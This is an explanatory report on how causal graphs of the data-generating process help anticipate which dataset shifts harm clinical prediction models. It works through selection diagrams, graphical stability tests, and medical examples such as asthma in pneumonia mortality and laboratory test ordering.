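# Anticipating harmful dataset shifts from causal graphs of the data-generating process

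## What is dataset shift, and what does a causal graph add to its description?

Dataset shift is a difference between the joint distribution of the data used to train a predictive model and that of the data the model receives in use. For example, a model fitted to one hospital's records may become less accurate when another hospital adopts it, or when doctors at the first hospital change how they order tests. The problem arises throughout statistics and machine learning, but many worked examples come from medicine, where patients, equipment and treatment policies differ between sites. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Researchers use these graphs to work out, before deploying a model, which changes would harm its performance and roughly how much.

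### Risk and the four classical shifts

Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f for a fixed model. A loss function ℓ(f(X), Y) scores each prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The risk of f under a distribution P is its expected loss:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. The model f is trained to have low risk under the training distribution P, but its risk for patients at a new site is its risk under the deployment distribution P′, which may be much higher.

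The standard guarantees of learning theory cover only the training distribution P. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) notes that the theorems that guarantee convergence to the lowest achievable risk assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution. He gives the example of a vision system that fails to recognise a cow on a beach because cows and beaches seldom appeared together in the training pictures. Such pictures would be just as rare in a larger sample from P.

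The classical taxonomy of shifts starts from the two ways of splitting a joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

Each classical shift changes one factor of a split and holds the other fixed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of each.

- Covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y | X) alone, as when a model trained on younger patients goes to work on an older population.
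- Concept shift changes P(Y | X) and leaves P(X) alone. A revised treatment protocol can do this, since the same patient features then lead to different outcomes.
- Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, changes P(Y) and leaves P(X | Y) alone. Disease is more common at one hospital, but the sick have the same symptoms at both.
- The remaining case changes P(X | Y) and leaves P(Y) alone. Different imaging equipment, for example, produces different pictures of the same pathology.

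These categories overlap. Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. At a prevalence of 10%, a patient with a positive result has a 50% chance of being sick. At a prevalence of 1%, the chance is about 8%. This is a pure label shift, because P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not, but P(Y | X) changes as a result. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare several components usually change together. Covariate shift can also harm a model, even though P(Y | X) stays the same. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that a model fitted to finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where training inputs were plentiful, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

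### Reading a causal graph

The taxonomy treats X as a single block, so it doesn't distinguish between an input that causes the outcome, one that results from it, and one that only shares a cause with it. A causal graph represents each input separately and shows how it is related to the outcome.

Butler and colleagues use the diagnosis of lung cancer as an example. Smoking raises the risk of cancer, so an arrow runs from smoking to cancer, and smoking is a *parent* of cancer. Cancer leads to weight loss, so another arrow runs from cancer to weight loss. Age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status affect both smoking and cancer, which makes them *confounders*, or common causes. They produce an association between smoking and cancer in addition to the one caused by smoking itself. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Cancer is a collider between smoking and, for example,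 asbestos exposure. Even if smokers and non-smokers in the general population had identical asbestos exposure, smoking and exposure would be associated among cancer patients, because a patient who never smoked is more likely to have another cause of the disease.

*D-separation* is the general rule for reading independence off a graph. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path in either of two situations:

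- the path passes through a non-collider that belongs to Z;
- the path passes through a collider, and neither that collider nor any of its descendants belongs to Z.

If Z blocks every path between A and B, then Z d-separates them, and A and B are independent given Z. In the cancer graph described above, every path from smoking to weight loss runs through cancer and then down to weight loss, so once the cancer variable is known, smoking carries no further information about weight loss. If the graph also had a direct arrow from smoking to weight loss, that conclusion would no longer follow, so leaving out an arrow is a substantive assumption about the world.

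Schölkopf gives the algebra behind the picture. Each variable takes its value from an assignment X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i stands for the parents of X_i and U_i for unexplained noise, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The joint distribution then factorises along the graph:

P(X_1, …, X_n) = P(X_1 | PA_1) × … × P(X_n | PA_n)

Each factor is a *mechanism*, the process that sets one variable given its direct causes.

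An intervention alters one or more of the assignments and leaves the rest in place. The *do operator* denotes the most drastic kind, which sets a variable to a constant. Let S be smoking, C cancer and A the confounders taken together. Observing that someone smokes and making someone smoke give different probabilities of cancer:

P(C | S = 1) = Σ_a P(a | S = 1) P(C | S = 1, a)

P(C | do(S = 1)) = Σ_a P(a) P(C | S = 1, a)

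The upper line averages over the kinds of people who smoke, while the lower line averages over everyone, because the intervention removes the arrows into S. Most dataset shifts are milder. They replace one mechanism with another, such as a new rule for ordering tests, so the variable still depends on its parents, but in a different way.

Observational data alone often cannot determine the causal graph. Schölkopf's example is the reported correlation between storks and birth rates across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. All three graphs can produce the same distributions over the two variables, so no amount of observational data on storks and births can distinguish them without further assumptions. Additional variables help because the graphs then imply conditional independences that researchers can test,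 but several graphs will often pass the tests. Researchers then need experiments or knowledge of the field to determine some of the arrows.

### Mechanisms that change one at a time

A joint distribution can be factorised in many ways. The choice hardly matters for prediction within one environment, but it matters a lot across environments. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) illustrates this with altitude A and temperature T. The causal factorisation is P(A) P(T | A). A flat country and a mountainous one differ in P(A), but P(T | A) carries over because air cools with height in both. The factorisation P(T) P(A | T) is equally valid, but both of its factors change between the two countries, because each depends on the distribution of altitudes as well as on how temperature varies with altitude.

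Two assumptions generalise the example. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, the distribution of each variable given its causes is a mechanism that gives no information about the other mechanisms and does not influence them. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few causal factors. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) bases this on the view that any change in a real-world distribution comes from a change in at least one mechanism.

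The hypothesis is only that small changes are usually sparse, and how far to trust it is partly an empirical question. A pandemic could alter disease prevalence, admission thresholds and testing policy within the same month. Even then, the causal factorisation provides a list of separate things to ask about, each corresponding to something a person could change.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, show what goes wrong with a non-causal list. In their example, doctors order a laboratory test O based partly on age and disease Y. An analyst who leaves age out of the mechanism could vary P(O | Y) while holding fixed the distribution of age given O and Y. The calculation produces no error, but the resulting distribution has a different mix of patient ages, which no real change in testing would cause.

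### One changed P(Y | X), several possible causes

Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that works at the hospital that built it but fails at another. The investigators notice that the input distribution has changed and try importance weighting, which weights each training patient in proportion to P′(x)/P(x) so that the training set resembles the new hospital. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors that produce different readings for the same patient. Importance weighting corrects for a change in P(X) but assumes that P(Y | X) is unchanged, and here the same reading corresponds to a different probability of sepsis at each hospital. The investigators need to recalibrate the measurements instead.

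They observe more generally that a change in P(Y | X) can come from a changed mechanism, a shift in an unmeasured confounder or selection into the data, and that each needs a different fix. In an invented example, let X = 1 mean that a patient has a catheter and Y = 1 that the patient develops an infection. Among patients with catheters, hospital A records infections in 30% and hospital B in 50%. Each of the following explanations fits both figures.

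*The mechanism differs.* Staff at B handle catheters less carefully, so the same patient would be at higher risk there. The estimate of P(Y | X) from A is wrong for B, and someone has to collect outcomes at B to fit a new one.

*A hidden confounder has shifted.* Severe illness U makes both catheters and infections more likely. At both hospitals, 60% of severely ill patients and 20% of other patients receive a catheter. Among catheterised patients, 60% of the severely ill and 20% of the others develop an infection. The hospitals differ only in how many patients are severely ill, 10% at A and 50% at B. The severely ill therefore make up a quarter of catheterised patients at A and three quarters at B, so the infection rates among catheterised patients are 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30 at A and 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50 at B. The mechanisms linking catheters to infection are the same at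 both hospitals. If the hospitals record severity, a model of P(Y | X, U) from A works unchanged at B.

*Selection distorts the records.* The true rate at B is also 30%, but B's file contains every infected patient and only three in seven of the uninfected. Out of 100 catheterised patients, the file contains 30 with an infection and 30 without. The model from A is correct for B's patients, and refitting it to B's file would make it worse. Giving each uninfected record a weight of 7/3 corrects the distortion.

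Data on X and Y from each hospital are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Adding a causal graph does not settle the question either, but the graph shows which additional facts would: nursing practice, the severity of illness, or the rule for including patients in the dataset.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

The direction of the arrow between X and Y affects which shifts to expect. Schölkopf and colleagues study the simplest setting, with one cause, one effect and no unobserved confounders. They distinguish *causal* prediction, where the inputs cause the outcome, from *anticausal* prediction, where the outcome causes the inputs.

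Their example of causal prediction uses a genomic sequence to predict how a cell will splice it. The splicing machinery is plausibly much the same in different species, although their sequences differ. P(Y | X) describes this machinery, so a change in P(X) gives no particular reason to think P(Y | X) has changed too. The causal structure therefore gives a reason to expect covariate shift, where P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not.

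Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal. The writer intends a 7, and the intention produces the image, so the stable mechanism is P(X | Y). The quantity a classifier needs, P(Y | X), depends on that mechanism and also on how often each digit occurs. When only the frequencies change, Bayes' rule supplies the correction:

P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P′(Y) / Σ_y P(X | y) P′(y)

For the diagnostic test described earlier, this formula needs only the new prevalence as a new input, and the probability of disease after a positive result falls from 50% to 8%. Butler and colleagues warn that if the change instead affects how a disease produces a symptom, the symptom can no longer be used to detect the disease. They also note that only diagnostic models can use anticausal prediction. A prognostic model forecasts an outcome that has not happened yet and so has had no effects.

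Schölkopf and colleagues tested one consequence of the distinction on published results for semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(X). In the causal direction, P(X) should contain no information about P(Y | X), so the method should help only when the problem is anticausal or confounded. They sorted 31 regression datasets by causal direction before re-analysing the errors. The method reduced error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the smallest value possible in a two-sided signed-rank test with seven pairs), but there was no significant improvement on nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). Results on 26 classification datasets showed the same pattern, though only three of those datasets were causal.

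This is decent support for a modest claim. The samples are small, the researchers sorted the datasets using their own judgement, and a non-significant result on nine datasets does not show that the effect is zero. The test is also about whether P(X) carries information about P(Y | X) within one dataset, which is related to, but different from, stability across environments. Many clinical models use both causes, such as age and smoking, and effects, such as laboratory values, so they fit neither category.

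### A running example: the laboratory test

Thams and colleagues illustrate their method with a small simulated clinic. This report uses an adapted version throughout, with three variables. Y is disease, present in half of the patients. O is whether a doctor orders a laboratory test, which happens for 73% of the sick (exactly 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.7311) and 27% of the healthy (exactly 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.2689). L is the test result, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.5 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy. Patients without a test get a placeholder value of L = 0.

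The arrows run from Y to O, from Y to L and from O to L, the last because a result exists only if someone orders the test. The factorisation is

P(Y, O, L) = P(Y) P(O | Y) P(L | O, Y)

and the three mechanisms are the prevalence of disease, the doctors' ordering habits and the behaviour of the test. Arrows join every pair of variables, so d-separation yields no independences at all. What the graph contributes here is the directions, and with them the list of things that could change separately. Both inputs are effects of the disease, which makes the task anticausal.

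The model predicts Y from O and L, choosing whichever diagnosis is more probable. For an untested patient the probability of disease is 0.2689 / (0.2689 + 0.7311) ≈ 0.27, so the prediction is "healthy". For a tested patient, take the log-odds of disease. Prevalence contributes nothing, since the two groups are equally large. The existence of a test contributes log(0.7311 / 0.2689) = 1. The result contributes the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities:

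−(L − 0.5)²/2 + (L + 0.5)²/2 = L

The log-odds are therefore 1 + L, so the model classifies a tested patient as sick when L exceeds −1. This cut-off is below zero, the midpoint between the two means, because the doctor's decision to test is itself evidence of disease.

The accuracy follows from the four groups of patients. Among tested patients who are sick, L exceeds −1 with probability Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.933, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Among tested patients who are healthy, L is at or below −1 with probability Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.309.

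| Group | Share of patients | Proportion classified correctly | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 0.366 | 0.933 | 0.341 |
| Sick, untested | 0.134 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, tested | 0.134 | 0.309 | 0.041 |
| Healthy, untested | 0.366 | 1 | 0.366 |

The contributions sum to an accuracy of 0.748, or a risk of 0.252 under the 0-or-1 loss. Thams and colleagues use cross-entropy loss instead, but accuracy is easier to check by hand. A rule that ignored the laboratory result and classified every tested patient as sick would have an accuracy of 0.731. The result therefore adds less than two percentage points, and almost all of the model's remaining improvement over chance comes from knowing which patients the doctors chose to test.

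## How do you write down which mechanisms may change?

Whether the model from the clinic example would work at a second clinic depends largely on whether doctors there order tests the same way. The causal graph may be correct for both clinics without showing whether their testing practices differ. Researchers therefore add another kind of node to mark the mechanisms that may differ between environments.

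### Shift nodes

*Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) introduced the notation for the related problem of applying the result of a randomised trial in one population to another. Its *selection diagram* is an ordinary causal graph with extra square nodes, here called shift nodes, that point at some of the variables. Under the rule given in *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014), a shift node points at a variable V_i, assigned by V_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), whenever the function f_i or the distribution of the noise U_i might differ between the two environments.

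Leaving out a shift node is a stronger claim than including one, because it asserts that the mechanism is the same in both environments, while a node only allows for a difference. An analyst can be cautious by adding more nodes, but if every variable has one, the environments need not share any mechanism, and data from one provide no basis for conclusions about the other. For the clinic, a single shift node pointing at O means that doctors may order tests differently elsewhere, but it also commits the analyst to assuming that the prevalence of disease and the behaviour of the test are the same. An analyst who doubts that the prevalence is the same would need to add a node pointing at Y.

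The position of the node affects the calculation that follows. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y within each level of a variable Z. The distribution of Z is different in New York. If Z is age, the shift node points at age, and the age-specific effects carry over. The overall effect in New York is then an average weighted by New York's ages, where P* denotes the New York distribution:

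P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Now let Z be language proficiency, which depends on age but has no effect on X or Y, and suppose neither city recorded age. If New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, the shift node points at proficiency. The overall effect from Los Angeles then holds in New York without adjustment, and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the node points at age, and the Los Angeles effect may be wrong for New York. The distributions of X, Y and Z in the two cities are not enough to distinguish these cases, so you have to know why proficiency differs.

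Butler and colleagues use the same squares in their *augmented causal graph*. Their shift variable has no probability distribution. It is a label for the environment, such as 1 for records from before the COVID-19 pandemic and 2 for records from after it. In their lung cancer graph, the label stands for the screening policy. Screening more age groups, and people who have never smoked, would find some cancers before patients had lost much weight, so they draw an arrow from the policy to weight loss. If the cancer node means a recorded diagnosis rather than the disease itself, the graph needs a second arrow from the policy to the diagnosis, because wider screening also changes who is diagnosed.

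A shift node can show that an arrow disappears in one environment, but Pearl and Bareinboim leave aside cases where the direction of causation reverses. The name "selection diagram" can mislead, since a shift node does not represent the selection of patients into a dataset. To represent that selection, the graph needs a variable S for inclusion in the data, with arrows into S from whatever determines inclusion.

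### Three kinds of change

A shift node shows where a change may occur but not what form it takes. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) introduced selection diagrams to prediction. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) then distinguished three kinds of change. Suppose V has parents X and W, and V = α + λX + μW + U.

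- An *arbitrary change of mechanism* replaces P(V | X, W) with any other conditional distribution. The new relationship need not be linear.
- A *mean shift* changes the intercept α and nothing else.
- An *edge-strength shift* changes the effect of one parent, for instance λ, the effect of X.

The definition of an edge-strength shift also covers non-linear mechanisms. It uses the *natural direct effect*, the average change in V when X moves from x to x′ while W keeps the value it would have had under x:

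E[V(x′, W(x)) − V(x)]

In the linear equation this equals λ(x′ − x).

In the clinic example, the log-odds that a doctor orders a test are −1 + 2Y, which gives the original rates of 73% for the sick and 27% for the healthy. Because O is a yes-or-no variable, the closest equivalent of a mean shift is a change in the −1. Raising it to 0 increases testing to 88% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. An edge-strength shift changes the 2. If it falls to 0, doctors test 27% of patients whether or not they are sick. An arbitrary change allows any pair of rates.

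All of these changes affect the best prediction. Before any shift, a tested patient's log-odds of disease are 1 + L. The 1 becomes log(0.88/0.50) ≈ 0.57 after the mean shift and 0 after the edge-strength shift, so a model that still adds 1 will overestimate the risk for every tested patient.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria mark possible changes on the graph's arrows. An edge-strength shift makes one arrow *unstable*, while an arbitrary change makes every arrow into the variable unstable. For a mean shift, they add an unstable arrow from a node that represents the environment. A graph with unstable arrows can be turned into a selection diagram by pointing a shift node at the head of each unstable arrow, but the diagram no longer shows which arrows into that variable may change. Suppose doctors order tests based on age and disease, and a new guideline changes only how they use age. The unstable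 arrow runs from age to the test order, O, whereas a shift node pointing at O would allow the effect of disease to change as well.

### The graphical test of stability

Let Z be the set of variables that a model uses as inputs. P(Y | Z) is stable if it is the same in every environment that the graph allows. A path is *active* if Z does not block it under the rules of d-separation. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria prove that P(Y | Z) is stable if two conditions hold:

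1. the mechanism that generates Y is stable;
2. no active path from Z to Y contains an unstable arrow.

In the clinic, the arrow Y → O is unstable and the mechanism of Y is stable. A model that uses both O and L fails the test because of the path O ← Y, which is the unstable arrow itself. Dropping O does not help, because it unblocks the path L ← O ← Y, which contains the same arrow. The placeholder value L = 0 still shows that nobody ordered a test. Among the distributions that condition on a subset of the observed inputs, only the one that uses no inputs passes, and it gives every patient the 50% prevalence.

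*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) describes the same difficulty with a hidden variable. A hospital wants to screen for meningitis using blood pressure and whether the patient takes beta blockers, which lower blood pressure. Smoking, which the hospital does not record, raises the risk of meningitis and also leads to heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers under policies that vary between hospitals. The path from beta blockers through smoking to meningitis is active and unstable, so the model must drop beta blockers. Once beta blockers are no longer an input, blood pressure is connected to meningitis through beta blockers and smoking, so the model must drop it too. The paper's algorithm finds such inputs by checking paths of increasing length from the outcome, and removes any input at the end of an unstable path. If the hospital recorded smoking, the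 model could keep all three inputs, because smoking would block the unstable path.

The path test, read literally, can pass an unstable prediction. Suppose two cities have different smoking rates, and a model with no inputs predicts the average cancer rate for everyone. No path starts from an empty Z, and smoking causes cancer in the same way in both cities, so both conditions hold even though the average cancer rate differs. A safer version uses the shift nodes directly and counts P(Y | Z) as stable if Z d-separates Y from every shift node. Here the path from the shift node through smoking to cancer is active, so the prediction correctly fails the test. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria use this version in their proof.

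Passing the shift-node test guarantees stability if the graph is correct, but failing it doesn't show how large the problem is. Estimating that requires numbers as well as a graph. Suppose a second clinic halves both of its ordering rates. The prediction for a tested patient is still right because the ratio between the rates is unchanged, but the true probability of disease for an untested patient rises from 27% to 42%.

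### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One program learned readable rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the episode and reports finding the same pattern with a newer method on one of the project's datasets, which contained 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died.

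The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate to below average. An invented example shows how large the reversal can be. Suppose that 25% of asthmatics and 11% of other patients would die without intensive care, and that 5% and 4% would die with it. A hospital that sends 90% of asthmatics and 10% of the others to intensive care will record death rates of 7% and 10.3%. If another hospital sends only 10% of each group, 23% of its asthmatics will die, while the rate for the others stays at 10.3%.

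To apply the test, let A stand for asthma, I for intensive care, M for death and F for the recorded findings about the pneumonia. A, I and F all affect M, and A also affects I.

1. The admission policy determines how A affects I, and it may differ elsewhere, so the arrow A → I is unstable. The mechanism of M is stable if the same patient with the same care faces the same risk everywhere.
2. A model that predicts M from A and F leaves the path A → I → M active. The path contains the unstable arrow, so P(M | A, F) fails.
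3. Adding I to the inputs blocks the path. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria conclude that P(M | F, A, I) would be stable if the data included intensive care.

That conclusion depends on the graph including every common cause of I and M. Doctors also send patients to intensive care because they look very ill, and the records may not fully capture how ill they look. This unrecorded severity, U, would have arrows to both I and M. Intensive care would then be a collider on the path A → I ← U → M, so using it as an input would open a new unstable path. Among patients in intensive care, those with asthma may be there because of the policy, while those without it are there because they are very ill. Comparing the two groups would again make asthma look protective.

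A further practical obstacle is that when a doctor decides whether to admit a patient, nobody yet knows whether that patient will go to intensive care. The useful prediction is what would happen under a specified level of care, which is a question about an intervention.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, gives a further explanation from the project's doctors, which is that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. This adds a path from asthma through early arrival to survival. If patients behave the same way at a hospital with a different admission policy, that part of the protective association would carry over. Deleting asthma from the model or reversing its sign by hand ignores the distinction between this part and the part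 that depends on admission policy.

Caruana and colleagues suspected that the same thing had happened with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also appeared to lower the risk of death. They found these terms because each input in their model has its own plot, which a person can inspect. The original project had rejected its more accurate neural networks for fear that they contained similar patterns that nobody could see. The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted medical knowledge. Inspection could miss an unstable association in the expected direction, because it would look like a sensible finding.

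### Donepezil and dementia

Butler and colleagues apply their graphs to a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its inputs are whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, and the level of p-tau217, a biomarker for the disease. A clinic with a conservative policy prescribes donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there is a sign that severe dementia is near. Another clinic prescribes it at the first symptoms. At this second clinic, a model trained at the conservative one would greatly overestimate the near-term risk for patients on the drug.

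The graph has an unobserved variable N, neurodegeneration, with arrows to the outcome Y, the prescription D and the biomarker B. A shift node S for the prescribing policy points at D. The arrow N → D is therefore unstable, and the test gives these results:

- With D and B as inputs, the path D ← N → Y is active and contains N → D, so P(Y | D, B) fails.
- With B alone, the remaining active path is B ← N → Y, and both of its arrows are stable. The path from S to Y is blocked at D, a collider outside the inputs. P(Y | B) passes.

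In the asthma case, the unstable variable lay between an input and the outcome, so recording it would have blocked the path if the simple graph was right. But donepezil is an effect of the same hidden cause as the outcome, so the unstable path is active only if the model includes donepezil as an input.

This again relies on the graph having no arrow D → Y. If donepezil delays severe symptoms, the graph needs that arrow, and the path B ← N → D → Y becomes active when D is not an input. Patients with the same biomarker level would then have different outcomes depending on their clinic's policy, so P(Y | B) would be unstable too. Butler and colleagues also note that the loss from using D may be small enough to accept, and suggest a stress test to check this.

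In the third case, the graph needs a variable for selection into the data. A specialised hospital trains a model to predict readmission with heart failure and uses severe asthma as an input. The two conditions are independent in the general population, but either can lead to admission, and the training data contain only admitted patients. Patients admitted without asthma therefore tend to have worse heart failure, which makes asthma look protective. This association would be weaker at a community hospital with a more inclusive admission policy.

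The data include only admitted patients, so they condition on admission, which is a collider, whichever inputs the model uses. Butler and colleagues advise against using asthma as it stands, because its association with readmission is unstable. Their graph also implies that the path from the admission policy through admission and heart failure to readmission is active even without asthma in the model, so the average readmission rate would differ between the hospitals too. They propose weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of admission, given asthma and heart failure. This requires data on people whom the hospital did not admit.

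### Where the list of possible changes comes from

The graph can only include possible changes that someone has thought of. Butler and colleagues recommend starting with the prediction target, the available inputs and the intended places of use, and bringing clinicians and engineers into the same discussion. To help people think of changes, they group the sources of variation in health data into three broad categories, which can overlap and are not exhaustive.

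The population changes when a model developed on hospital patients is used in general practice, where patients are usually at an earlier stage of disease. The shift node points at severity. If nothing else differs and the model's inputs include a good measure of severity, the prediction can still pass the test.

*Observation and exposure.* A model may learn from body mass index measured in a clinic and then receive self-reported values. The graph needs separate nodes for a patient's actual and recorded body mass index, with the shift node pointing at the recorded one, because a single node would not distinguish a change in how people report their weight from a change in the weight itself. This category also covers differences in whom hospitals admit and treat, as with the policies on intensive care and donepezil.

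The definition of the outcome can change. Sepsis-3 based the diagnosis of sepsis on signs of organ dysfunction, whereas Sepsis-2 had used signs of inflammation. If the model predicts the recorded diagnosis, the shift node points directly at Y. No set of inputs can block that arrow, so every P(Y | Z) fails the test. The developers need new labels, which they can produce from the old records only if those records contain the measurements the new definition requires.

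For hospital records, the ordering of tests is an obvious place for a shift node. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) cites a model that predicted death within three years from one hospital's records. For 68% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more predictive than the result. Local policy and doctors' preferences affect that timing, so its association with death may not hold at another hospital.

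Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria distinguish methods in which a user specifies the possible shifts from methods that search for stable predictors in data from several environments. Specifying the shifts requires expertise, but it makes clear which changes a model is meant to withstand. Searching the data takes less expertise, but the data must contain the relevant variation. If five hospitals all use the same brand of scanner, their data contain no information about what happens with another brand.

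Once there is a graph, data from several sites can also help place the shift nodes. If the sites record every relevant variable, researchers can estimate P(V | parents) at each site and look for differences. A difference is evidence for a shift node, but agreement only shows that the mechanism did not differ among those sites. Without a graph, the comparison is much less informative. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that one changed mechanism can alter the distributions of many variables, and that two populations can have identical distributions even though their mechanisms differ.

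Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) object that earlier graph-based methods assume a fully known causal graph. Their framework, I-SPEC, instead learns part of the graph from data. This reduces experts' work, but people still have to judge which changes could occur at sites that have supplied no data.

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing a selection diagram requires more knowledge than drawing a causal graph of a single population, because one must also know which mechanisms the populations share. Butler and colleagues say that some researchers in epidemiology already draw causal graphs routinely, but that in other areas it may be hard even to guess which shifts will occur. They add that professional norms and how resources are allocated can affect a model's performance in ways that may not fit into a graph. Their three cases illustrate how to reason from an existing graph. Butler and colleagues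 did not test whether different groups of clinicians would draw the same graph, or whether those graphs would include the changes that later caused harm.

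## Why do some shifts ruin a model while others leave it intact?

The accuracy of the clinic model depends on only three numbers that could change, so it is a convenient place to compare harms. Let π be the prevalence of disease, q₁ the proportion of sick patients whom doctors test, and q₀ the proportion of healthy patients whom they test. As before, the model is right about 93.3% of tested sick patients and 30.9% of tested healthy patients, and it calls every untested patient healthy. Its accuracy is therefore

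π × 0.933 q₁ + (1 − π) × (1 − 0.691 q₀)

At the original testing rates, the model is right about 68.2% of the sick (its sensitivity) and 81.4% of the healthy (its specificity).

If prevalence falls from 50% to 20% and doctors still test 73.1% of the sick and 26.9% of the healthy, they test 0.2 × 0.731 + 0.8 × 0.269 = 36% of patients, down from 50%. Accuracy rises from 0.748 to 0.2 × 0.682 + 0.8 × 0.814 = 0.788. At another clinic, prevalence is still 50%, but doctors test 36% of the sick and 36% of the healthy, and accuracy is 0.544. The overall testing rate is the same at both clinics, so you couldn't tell from that rate alone which one had a problem.

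A shift changes the risk of a fixed model by moving patients between groups that the model classifies well and groups that it classifies badly. A fall in prevalence replaces sick patients with healthy ones, but the model's accuracy is not very different for the two, so overall accuracy stays between 0.682 and 0.814 at any prevalence. Accuracy differs much more between tested and untested patients. If a sick patient no longer gets a test, the chance of a correct classification falls from 93% to zero, and if a healthy patient gets an unnecessary test, it falls from 100% to 31%.

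| Change at the clinic | Prevalence | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 27% | 0.748 |
| Disease becomes rarer | 20% | 73% | 27% | 0.788 |
| Doctors test regardless of disease | 50% | 36% | 36% | 0.544 |
| Doctors test more of everyone | 50% | 88% | 50% | 0.738 |
| Doctors test less of everyone | 50% | 50% | 12% | 0.692 |
| Doctors stop testing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |
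| Doctors target tests better | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.885 |
| Doctors test only the healthy | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.154 |

The last row shows the worst result that any ordering policy could produce at this prevalence. No real clinic would adopt a policy that produces it, so a useful worst-case calculation has to limit how much the policy can change.

A change in the same mechanism can also help the model. When doctors test 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, a test order becomes stronger evidence of disease than it was in the training data, and accuracy rises to 0.885. The model still relies on an unstable association, as it does in the last row.

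Smaller changes in test ordering also have uneven effects. In the rows for "more" and "less" testing, the log-odds of a test change by the same amount in opposite directions, but accuracy falls by almost six percentage points with less testing and by one with more. An increase about a third as large, with 79% of the sick and 34% of the healthy tested, would raise accuracy slightly, to 0.752. In their simulation using cross-entropy loss, Thams and colleagues also found that a small increase in testing helped, a large one hurt, and a decrease did more damage than an increase.

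### The prevalence of Y

When only prevalence changes, P(X | Y) stays the same, and so do the model's sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy is the average of these two, weighted by the proportions of sick and healthy patients, so the shift does little harm if they are close together. In many models for rare diseases, they are far apart. A model with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99% has an accuracy of 98% when one patient in a hundred is sick, but only 64.5% when half of them are.

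P(Y | X) changes even when accuracy holds up. At a prevalence of 20%, the log-odds of disease for a tested patient are L − 0.39, but the model uses 1 + L. For a patient whose result is exactly 0, the model gives a 73% probability, but the true probability is 40%. Of the patients the model classifies as sick, 52% are healthy, up from 21% at the original clinic.

The rise in accuracy to 0.788 is therefore a poor indicator of how well the model works. Calling every patient healthy would give 0.800 at that clinic, and the best rule based on O and L would give 0.839. The task became easier, and the model's accuracy rose by less than it could have.

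### A cause of Y

Prevalence usually differs for a reason, such as the patients' age. For example, half of the original clinic's patients might be old, with a prevalence of 80%, and half young, with a prevalence of 20%. Age affects test orders and results only through the disease. A second clinic sees only young patients. For a model without age as an input, this is the fall in prevalence described above, and its accuracy is 0.788. If X includes age, P(Y | X) is the same at both clinics. A model trained with age already uses the lower prevalence for young patients, so its accuracy at the second clinic is 0.839 without refitting.

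P(Y | X) is stable when a cause of Y changes, as long as the model's inputs include that cause and the other mechanisms stay the same. The risk can still change, for several reasons that call for different responses.

A model may do worse after a shift because the new patients are harder to predict. If a disease affects 5% of the young and 40% of the old, and age is the only input, the most accurate rule is to classify everyone as healthy. That rule is wrong for 5% of young patients and 40% of old ones. Retraining on older patients would produce the same rule, so only better inputs would help.

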